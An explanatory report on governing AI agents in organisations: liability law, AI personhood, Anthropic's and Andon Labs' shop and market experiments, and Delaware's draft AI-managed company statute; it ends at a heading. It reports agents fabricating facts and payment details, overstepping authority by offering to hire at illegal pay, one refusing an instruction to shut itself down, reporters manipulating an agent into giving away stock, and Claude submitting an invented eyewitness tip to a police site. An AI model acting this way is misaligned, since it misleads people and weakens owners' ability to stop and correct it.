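# Governing AI systems that take part in firms and institutions: accountability, the distribution of AI wealth, and human agency

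## What it means for a machine to take part in an organisation

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes part in an organisation when its output becomes one of the organisation's own decisions or actions, such as an order to a supplier, a refused benefit claim, a work rota or a vote at a board meeting. Producing text or images for people to use is not enough. Most of the systems that take part are AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions, such as paying, ordering or signing, without a person approving each step. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) make a similar distinction for whole economies in *The Agentic Economy*: a firm may use AI tools without delegating any meaningful economic action to them.

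Once a firm or public office delegates work to a machine, three questions follow: who is accountable for what the machine does, who receives the wealth it produces, and whether people can still understand, refuse and change its decisions. The answers depend on how much the organisation has delegated.

### Choosing a supplier, four ways

Suppose a furniture maker spends 100,000 euros a year on packaging. A new supplier offers the same boxes for 90,000 and asks for a deposit of 5,000. The firm saves 10,000 a year if the offer is sound, but if the supplier goes bankrupt before delivering, the firm loses the deposit and its customers wait longer for their tables.

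At the lowest level of participation, the AI only advises. It ranks the offers, and the firm's buyer picks one. If she picks badly, she answers to her manager and the firm answers to its customers, just as if she had used a spreadsheet. The firm keeps the money the AI saves, and the buyer can stop the AI by ignoring its ranking.

One level up, the AI decides subject to approval. It chooses the supplier and drafts the order, and a manager approves it. Legally little changes, since the firm still places the order through an employee, but the manager now answers for a choice he did not make and may have reviewed for only ten seconds. The firm saves more because each order takes less staff time. The manager can stop any order, provided he reads it, but he may still approve a bad one because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows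 it is wrong. Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme and Europe's legal right to a human decision provide evidence on how such checks work.

At the third level, the AI acts alone. It compares the offers overnight, places the order and pays the deposit. No employee chose the supplier, so the firm is accountable for the order. If the order causes a loss, the firm may try to recover it from the AI's developer. The firm's savings may now include the buyer's salary. Someone can switch the AI off in the morning, but the deposit will already have been paid.

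Finally, the AI may hold a formal post. The firm could set up a subsidiary to buy its packaging and name an AI as the subsidiary's manager, much like Delaware's proposed company managed by an AI agent. Anyone who wants to overrule the manager then needs a legal power to do so, such as an owner's right to dismiss it. The owners still receive the profits, but they may not have to cover the losses. If the subsidiary has 1,000 euros in the bank, a creditor may be able to collect only that amount.

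The first three levels condense a scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a crude one run unattended. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent with only a calculator may work for days without supervision, while one with many tools may stop regularly to ask for feedback. The furniture maker must therefore decide both what the agent may access, such as the bank account, and when it must ask. Their scale does not cover the formal post, which is a legal fact that software settings cannot create or remove.

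McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about their organisations' use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above a billion dollars said theirs was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 percent. Use is also patchy within firms. Across the whole sample, no more than 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in any one function. The survey defined agents as systems able to plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously. This covers both a purchasing agent that needs a manager's approval and one that pays on its own, so the figures show how widely agents are used better than they show how much authority organisations have given them.

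### Who answers under present law

The law of agency, which is older than computers, governs these cases. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, acts. An agent's acts bind the principal when they fall within the authority the principal gave, or appeared to outsiders to give. A human buyer who signs a packaging contract therefore commits her employer. She also owes the employer loyalty and care, and the employer has remedies against her if she takes a bribe. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an order from an AI agent can also bind the firm that deployed it, but the AI agent cannot owe duties, so they have to fall on somebody else.

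An AI system cannot owe anything because it lacks legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. People have this capacity because they are human, while companies have it because lawmakers find it useful. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recount the traditional origin of the idea, a commentary of 1250 in which Pope Innocent IV described how a monastery could hold certain rights although it had no soul.

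Most companies also have limited liability, which means that an owner can lose what she put into the company but does not otherwise owe its debts. If she puts in 10,000 euros and the company, which owns nothing else, causes damage of 500,000, the victims can take the 10,000 but not her house. The rule encourages people to invest in risky ventures that they do not run themselves, but it leaves some victims unpaid.

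The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement does not bind the courts. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the Taskforce's view that, under English law, an AI system cannot owe duties or incur liability, and that contract and negligence law can usually settle who pays. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the central passage, under which a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

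When a firm replaces its buyer with an AI agent, someone harmed by the agent can therefore find it harder to win a claim than if an employee had caused the same loss. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, a rule known as vicarious liability. The Taskforce finds that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI as such. Without a contract to rely on, the victim will generally have to show that a person or a company was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent.

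The European Union has partly closed that gap for products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, covers software and AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the main changes. The producer is liable for a defect without proof of fault, even if the defect arises as the system learns after deployment. A court will presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered. In England, by contrast, liability without fault typically covers AI only when it is built into a physical product.

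The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from pleading that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won with that plea, and one, Air Canada, that had tried it. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he claimed it, the airline refused and described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

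Industry groups feared that the Californian bill would also exclude relevant evidence about how an AI behaved. The enacted text still allows a defendant to argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. That is sensible, but it means that, as under the English statement, a firm may owe a stranger nothing if it took reasonable care and its agent did something nobody could have foreseen.

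### The dispute over tools and actors

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a case for treating AI as an actor. They accept that people should answer for harms they could have prevented, but argue that often nobody could have. An AI agent makes countless decisions that no human reviews, and a principal who reviewed them all would spend on supervision what the agent was meant to save. They compare punishing only principals to a legal system in which a Wal-Mart employee commits murder and only Wal-Mart faces the consequences. The employee knows his own plans and can easily prevent the crime, so the law needs a way to punish him directly. The AI doesn't have to be conscious for this argument to apply, as long as it pursues goals and responds to sanctions that obstruct those goals.

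One proposal for making sanctions possible is the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It would hold money and computing power, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate, so that a victim could trace the act to the company and then to its owners. An A-corp that caused harm would lose resources that its AI managers need for their goals, so the managers would learn to take care. Managers that handed control to unreliable subordinates would waste their resources and fail.

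The tracing part of this plan looks useful regardless of the rest. The deterrence part is a prediction that assumes AI managers will guard a company's funds much as a self-interested human would, and that competition will eliminate those that do not before they do serious damage. The Wal-Mart comparison is also weaker than it first appears. A murderer goes to prison and pays with his own money, whereas an A-corp starts with whatever its owners chose to give it, so a judgment against it may amount to a capped judgment against them.

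That ceiling is the critics' main concern. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued in 2017 that legal personality for AI would mostly help companies push responsibility onto artificial entities. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) recounts that the same worry contributed to the rejection of the European Parliament's 2017 idea of "electronic persons". Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has since made the point in economic terms, in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and observes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. If a firm with a million euros runs a hundred agents and one of them causes 500,000 euros of damage, the victim can collect in full. If the firm first splits itself into a hundred companies with 10,000 euros each, the victim collects only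 10,000. Minimum capital requirements for each company do little when owners can create as many companies as they like. Zucca argues that insurance-style pooling also fails, because many entities run on the same underlying model and one defect can affect all of them at once.

Defenders of legal status for AI reply that the present system already hides responsibility. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* argues that a consequential decision passes through developers, operators and others, each of whom can point to the next. It proposes using legal status to make the machine's decisions visible, while keeping liability with the operating company. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses another intermediate position, under which AI agents would have legal duties but no rights. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls some AI systems a fourth kind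 of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises, but expressly declines to call them persons. It is therefore possible to regard AI as an actor and still hold its owner liable.

The hardest cases are agents with no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) borrows a remedy from maritime law, in which a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. This works for ships because they are worth money and cannot copy themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes preventing the situation. An agent without a clear owner could not register, and an agent that lost its principal would lose its authority once its credentials expired.

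Legislators have so far sided with the critics. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood, and *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would also stop anyone using AI as a shield from criminal liability. On the current arguments, refusing personhood seems the safer default. Supporters of the actor view are right that harms nobody could foresee leave a gap, but a company with little money does not fill it. Compulsory insurance might, as might making owners liable for more than they invested, and neither requires making the AI a person.

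### Where the saving goes

Ownership and contracts determine who gains from automation. Economists measure how income is divided using the labour share, the part of national income paid for work. The rest goes to owners of capital. A firm with an output of 100 that pays 60 in wages has a labour share of 60 percent. If it automates and pays only 30 in wages for the same output, its labour share falls to 30 percent. The 30 saved on wages goes to the owners, less whatever they pay for the AI.

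Suppose instead that automation doubles output to 200 while the wage bill stays at 60. The labour share again drops to 30 percent, yet the workers together earn as much as before. The labour share measures how income is divided, so it can fall without workers becoming poorer. A fall at one firm also does not necessarily lower the national share, because people who lose wages there may earn them elsewhere, and competition may lead the firm to pass part of the saving to customers as lower prices.

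McKinsey's survey suggests that much of this shift is expected but has not yet happened. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year before. 39 percent expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. In the previous survey, 32 percent had expected a reduction, and about half that share now report that one happened.

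### Three senses of human agency

Human agency is people's ability to understand, influence, refuse and reverse the decisions that shape their lives. The phrase covers at least three things, and a measure that protects one may not protect the others.

The narrowest form of human agency is control over one decision. The manager who can cancel an order has it, and so does a benefit claimant who can make an official reopen a refusal. Workers also have bargaining power when their employer would struggle without them, which is why the buyer at the furniture firm can ask for a raise or turn down a bad shift. If an AI agent takes over her job and she stays on to supervise it, she may be entitled to override every order but have very little leverage over her pay. Political influence is broader still, because it lets citizens shape the laws and taxes that affect all of these arrangements. They have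 this influence through their votes, and also because the government needs their work and money.

Gondauri and Batiashvili use the term "human sovereignty" for an economy in which humans keep responsibility for goals, limits, exceptions and the final override. A firm could meet that standard with three executives and no other staff, leaving its former employees with no part in its decisions.

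## AI agents that run a shop and trade for people

### An office shop run by Claude

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, and the customers were Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company set up the shop with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety. The two companies told the agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

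Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs to have someone fill the fridge for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and the emails never reached the outside world. Claudius set prices and granted discounts on its own, but people at Andon Labs handled every delivery.

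The shop lost money. Its steepest loss began when an employee asked, half-jokingly, for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Others wanted one too, so Claudius bought a large batch, then sold the cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up costs. When a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind and missed the chance to make 85 dollars. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes. One of them pointed out that a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly every customer was an Anthropic employee. Claudius agreed and announced the end of the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

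It also invented facts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March it reported a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not establish what triggered this episode. The false payment instructions could have harmed customers, and a real shop would struggle to make customers bear the cost of following them. Air Canada, similarly, was held responsible for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt.

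Anthropic blamed much of this on poor tools and on training that makes the model too eager to please, and expected both to improve. Other businesses that Andon Labs ran with AI agents had similar trouble. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

### What the second phase changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up report (December 2025) covers the months when newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran the business. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. Anthropic gives much of the credit to requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery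 dates before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed in the same period, and customers grew tired of haggling, it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from a more capable model.

Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, but this did little good. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. A firm that uses one AI agent to approve another's decisions may get very little checking.

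The mistakes that could have broken the law came to light because a human colleague happened to be reading along. When an engineer offered to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts in the United States. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for 10 dollars an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. It also could not pay suppliers, because Anthropic withheld a payment tool so that a person would check every purchase.

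Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that business went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

### A shop and a café in 2026

Andon Labs has since signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, given an agent named Luna 100,000 dollars and a company credit card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the books, candles and games to sell, set the opening hours and recruited the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*.

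By September 2026 the 100,000 dollars had shrunk to 60,000. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Some of the 40,000 dollars presumably went into fitting out the premises, so the monthly loss may be smaller than it looks, but this is still a poor result for a shop on a busy street.

A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

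Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is much more optimistic. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports what Petersson told Fortune at a business conference in June. He doubted that humans could do much better than the vending machine after its first year, and he said the newer businesses had no human decision-makers, though he conceded that simple operations suit the agents best. His claim about vending machines fits the record of the second phase, at least where customers behave honestly, but his claim about decision-makers does not fit what happened when Luna had to deal with a bad employee.

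The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs then told it to search its records for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Stan points out that the workers are employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company is responsible for their wages and the rent, so the case is legally easy, but it would be harder with an AI-managed company of the kind proposed in Delaware.

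One of the shop's clerks told IEEE Spectrum, in a passage Slashdot quotes, that it almost felt as if he ran the store himself alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, for instance when going to the back room would leave nobody on the shop floor. He has this narrow form of agency partly because the shop could not function without him. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a product that lets other people hand a business to its agents, with access to email, phone and bank accounts. Businesses that use Pion may not offer their own workers the same guarantees.

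Lichtenberg also describes a trial in which some 25 Fortune journalists gave orders to an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. It rejected a letter forged on hotel notepaper to make a request look official. It also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and return control to a human. Both refusals may have been right, just as a shop assistant would be right not to close the shop on a customer's orders. But the owner must be able to stop the agent, and because the agent can be wrong about who is speaking, it is safer to have a switch that works even if the agent refuses.

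### A market where agents did the haggling

An agent that runs a shop deals with people, who can exploit it or help it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which agents instead traded second-hand goods with each other for 69 of the company's San Francisco employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee's agent, with 100 dollars to spend, then posted advertisements, made offers and closed deals without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees met to hand over the goods. When asked afterwards, 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

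The employees did not know that the company was running four versions of the market at once. In two, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, a difference in results is good evidence of a difference between the models.

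People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was $20.05, so each gap was about an eighth of the price. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated price gaps cover only completed sales, and Anthropic cautions that they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

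Anthropic concludes that the people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. The survey supports this, but the evidence is weaker than the price evidence for the gap. Deals made by the two models scored 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point fairness scale, but the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so opposite complaints could cancel out in the average. A better test comes from 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and who ranked what they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred their Opus result and eleven their Haiku result. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if the model made no difference to their ranking. With so few people, though, some may still have noticed. Rankings may also depend on more than price, since a person may sensibly prefer the market in which she paid more but got an item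 she wanted.

Anthropic showed these participants the results of all four markets before they answered, which ordinary customers would not see. The owner of the bicycle could compare 38 dollars with 65, but in a real market she would see only the 38 and have no reason to complain.

She could not easily have protected herself by giving better instructions either. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. They also had no statistically significant effect on the sale price once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that this is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents does affect results.

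### Agentic inequality and equal budgets

Agentic inequality is the advantage of people who have better AI agents, or more of them, over people who have worse ones or none. Rich people have always been able to hire better lawyers and brokers. Agents could extend that advantage to purchases too small to hire a broker for, and Project Deal suggests that people with worse agents may not realize they are getting worse deals. If the gap between good and bad agents were also an eighth of the price elsewhere, a household that spent 10,000 dollars a year on negotiable purchases would lose around 1,200 dollars by using the weaker agent. That assumption is doubtful, because most groceries, unlike used bicycles, have a list price.

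To contain this, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, suggests giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for scarce resources in auctions. The idea goes back to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined castaways dividing an island's resources. Each gets an equal number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction is fair if nobody ends up preferring someone else's bundle to her own.

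In a hypothetical small auction of this kind, two neighbours, Anna and Ben, use agents to bid for three free Saturday sessions in a workshop they share. Both value the morning at 50 points, the afternoon at 30 and the evening at 20. Each agent receives 100 credits, which are worthless outside the auction, and submits one sealed bid per session. The highest bid wins each session. Anna's agent divides its credits in proportion to the value of the sessions. Ben's agent is more skilful and has analysed earlier auctions, so it predicts this split.

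| Session | Value to each | Anna's bid | Ben's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 50 | 50 | 51 | Ben |
| Afternoon | 30 | 30 | 31 | Ben |
| Evening | 20 | 20 | 18 | Anna |

Ben gets sessions worth 80 points and Anna gets one worth 20, although they had the same budget and wanted the same things. Anna would swap with Ben, so the result fails Dworkin's test. The equal budget helped her a little, because with 103 credits Ben's agent could have bid 51, 31 and 21 and taken all three sessions.

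Changing the rules would help her more. The auctioneer could replace sealed bids with posted prices of 100 credits for the morning, 60 for the afternoon and 40 for the evening. Each neighbour could then afford either the morning alone or the other two sessions together, and both options are worth 50 points. One could take the morning and the other the rest, and neither would envy the other. With no bids to predict, Ben's agent would lose its advantage from predicting Anna's. In practice the auctioneer would have to find such prices by raising the price of whatever too many people want, which is harder with many goods and buyers.

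Equal budgets offset unequal wealth, but unequal bidding skill requires an auction that does not reward it. Neither remedy addresses how well an agent understands what its client wants. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which no auction rule could have prevented. Project Deal was also a rough test of equal budgets, since every agent started with 100 dollars, and the Haiku users still got worse prices.

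A scheme like this would also have to give each person one budget, however many agents they use. Otherwise someone with ten agents would have ten budgets, much as a firm could divide itself into many small companies to limit what its creditors can collect. The organiser would need to know which person each agent acts for.

The gap in skill can also change quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

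So a client who picked the best model could expect about twice as many acceptable results as one who picked another leading model released shortly before. These results don't show how freelancers' pay would change. The index also makes the shopkeeping experiments of 2025 look out of date as a guide to what agents can do, though it measures finished pieces of work, not how well agents deal with suppliers, staff and people trying to trick them over months.

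### The false tip in Philadelphia

The people affected by both of Anthropic's experiments had agreed to take part, but on 18 July 2026 an agent affected people who had not. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model from Project Deal, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) recounts that Claude used the site's form to indicate that it might know something about one of the murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account.

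The tip ended up as spam, so it probably caused the police little trouble. But Anthropic notified them only on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had submitted the form, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and reminded the company that such cases involve grieving families.

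Anthropic had built the model, chosen the task and run the test, so it was clearly accountable for the tip. But for eleven weeks the police could not hold it to account, because they had no reason to connect the tip with an AI. Only Anthropic, which had records of the test, could have made that connection.

A liability rule therefore does little for victims who do not know that an AI has affected them. They also need the operator to monitor what its agents do outside the company and to tell the people concerned promptly. The digital certificates that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose for the official acts of AI-run companies could help, if website forms can read them. If the tip had carried a certificate, the police would have known its source in July, without waiting for Anthropic to find it.

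Prevention would have been even easier. An agent that is allowed to press "submit" on any page it opens will eventually send something to a stranger. Anderson reports that Anthropic disclosed a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

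## Delaware's proposed company managed by an AI agent

Luna runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco but holds no legal post there. A draft law in Delaware would let an AI agent legally manage a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The law could have effects well beyond Delaware, because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

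In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft a law for an AI "sandbox", where selected firms test something new under supervision and with fewer rules. Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) gave January 2026 as the deadline, but the draft is dated 2 June. On 19 November Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly. Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's bulletin published five days later, notes that the bill must wait until the legislature returns in January 2027. Because the bill creates a new tax, it will then need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators.

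### How an AIC would work

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would give each AIC exactly one owner, called the "member". The owner would put in cash, pick an AI agent to run the business and receive the profits. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do, including filing lawsuits, though the draft rules out banking. If the AIC lost its agent, the owner would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

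To form an AIC, the owner would file a public certificate that names the owner, declares that an AI agent manages the company and describes the company's purpose in reasonable detail. Naming the owner would help people with a claim against the company, since the founder of an ordinary Delaware limited liability company (LLC), the usual form for a small business, does not have to name its owners publicly.

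The agent must document every action in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. The draft does not require the record to include reasons. An entry showing that the agent paid a supplier $5,000 would apparently be enough, even if it left out why the agent trusted that supplier.

Lawsuits often depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. Section 81-103 therefore presumes that the agent and its company know every fact the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. An AIC that signed an illegal onion contract, as Anthropic's shop agents nearly did, would have difficulty claiming that it didn't know about the ban, because a language model that can recite the Onion Futures Act can derive the ban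 from its training.

These presumptions make it easier to win against the company, but they do not apply to the owner, who may know far less than the agent.

### When the owner would have to pay

Under Section 81-303, only the AIC is liable for its debts. The section also protects the owner from creditors who argue that the AIC was merely the owner's instrument, or that the owner was the principal for whom the AIC acted. The protection against the second argument applies only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act.

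To pass that test, the AIC must be able to stay in business and pay its debts as they fall due, and it must have enough capital for its kind of business. Its total assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or in securities it can quickly turn into cash. The draft gives no figure for the minimum.

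Even if the AIC passes, an owner loses the shield if they used the company for fraud or for a "willful violation of law", or allowed business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to cover an owner who should have known that the conduct was of a kind the law prohibits, which sounds more like carelessness than deliberate lawbreaking.

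The owner may also be liable in another way, because section 81-302 allows other law to hold owners liable for their own conduct. Suppose an owner appoints an agent that has already failed its safety tests. The victim would argue that this was the owner's own negligence. The owner would reply that choosing a manager is part of "acting as a member", which section 81-303 protects. The draft does not settle who is right.

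### Who pays for a million-dollar mistake

Suppose a Delaware company forms an AIC whose agent controls the cooling in other firms' warehouses. The AIC's only assets are $301,000 in cash. It owes $200,000 to suppliers and $1,000 in annual tax to the state, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $50,000. It therefore needs more than $251,000 in assets, so it passes the test, assuming it also meets the vaguer parts.

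One night the agent switches off the cooling at a client's warehouse to save electricity, and food worth a million dollars spoils. The draft does not require the AIC to carry insurance, and it has none. A court orders the AIC to pay the client in full.

The state collects its 1,000 dollars first, because the draft gives the annual tax first priority in an insolvency. That leaves 300,000 dollars for debts of 1.2 million. If the suppliers and the client rank equally, each receives 25 cents on the dollar. The client gets 250,000 dollars and loses 750,000, and the suppliers, who had nothing to do with the accident, lose 150,000. The owner's stake in the AIC is now worthless, but section 81-303 appears to protect the owner's other assets because the AIC passed the capital test on the night of the accident.

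Section 81-402, by contrast, requires the owner to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. Counting the client's claim, the AIC would need assets of more than 1,251,000 dollars to pass the test again. The owner would have to add just over 950,000 dollars, and every creditor could then collect in full.

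| Outcome | Owner adds after the accident | Suppliers receive (owed 200,000) | Client receives (owed 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield holds | 0 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Owner must top up and can afford it | just over 950,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Owner must top up but has only 200,000 | 200,000 | 83,333 | 416,667 |

The owner could argue that the duty exists to keep a working business sound and ends when the business fails. An owner may dissolve an AIC at any time, and section 81-303 excludes liability for its debts even "by way of contribution". Judging the shield by the AIC's capital at the time of the act would also make little sense if the owner had to cover the loss anyway.

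Creditors could answer that the duty arose as soon as the food spoiled, before any dissolution, and that the owner owes the money to the AIC rather than to the client. The wording seems to favour the creditors, since the duty has no cap and no exception for large losses. But on their reading the shield would give little protection to any owner with money, and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive for joining the programme. Legislators should resolve this conflict before they vote, because a firm considering forming an AIC cannot tell whether it is risking 100,000 dollars or a million.

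Section 81-704 adds to the confusion by obliging the AIC to reimburse its owner for amounts the owner incurs in lawsuits because of being the owner. It makes exceptions for breaches of the owner's duties of loyalty and care and for improper payouts, but not for a failure to top up. Under a literal reading, an owner whom creditors force to pay in 950,000 dollars might demand the same sum back. A court would probably refuse, but adding an exception for failure to top up would remove the doubt.

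A small shortfall can also expose the owner to a much larger liability. Suppose the AIC had paid its owner 60,000 dollars the week before the accident. Its assets would have fallen to 241,000 dollars, about 10,000 short of what the test requires. An owner who knew the payout was improper would have to return the excess. The AIC would also have failed the test on the night of the accident, so the client could argue that the owner was liable for the whole million. The draft lets the AI agent approve payouts, so the owner could lose the liability shield because of an error in the agent's arithmetic.

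The third row of the table may be the most realistic. The general rules allow individuals to own an AIC, but only an "entity" can apply to the sandbox, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. Every owner during the trial would therefore be a company, usually with limited liability of its own. Applicants must prove at the start that they have adequate capital, but the draft doesn't clearly require them to keep it. A wealthy firm could own the AIC through a thinly funded subsidiary, and the duty to top up would be worth only what that subsidiary owned.

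### Getting into the sandbox and out of it

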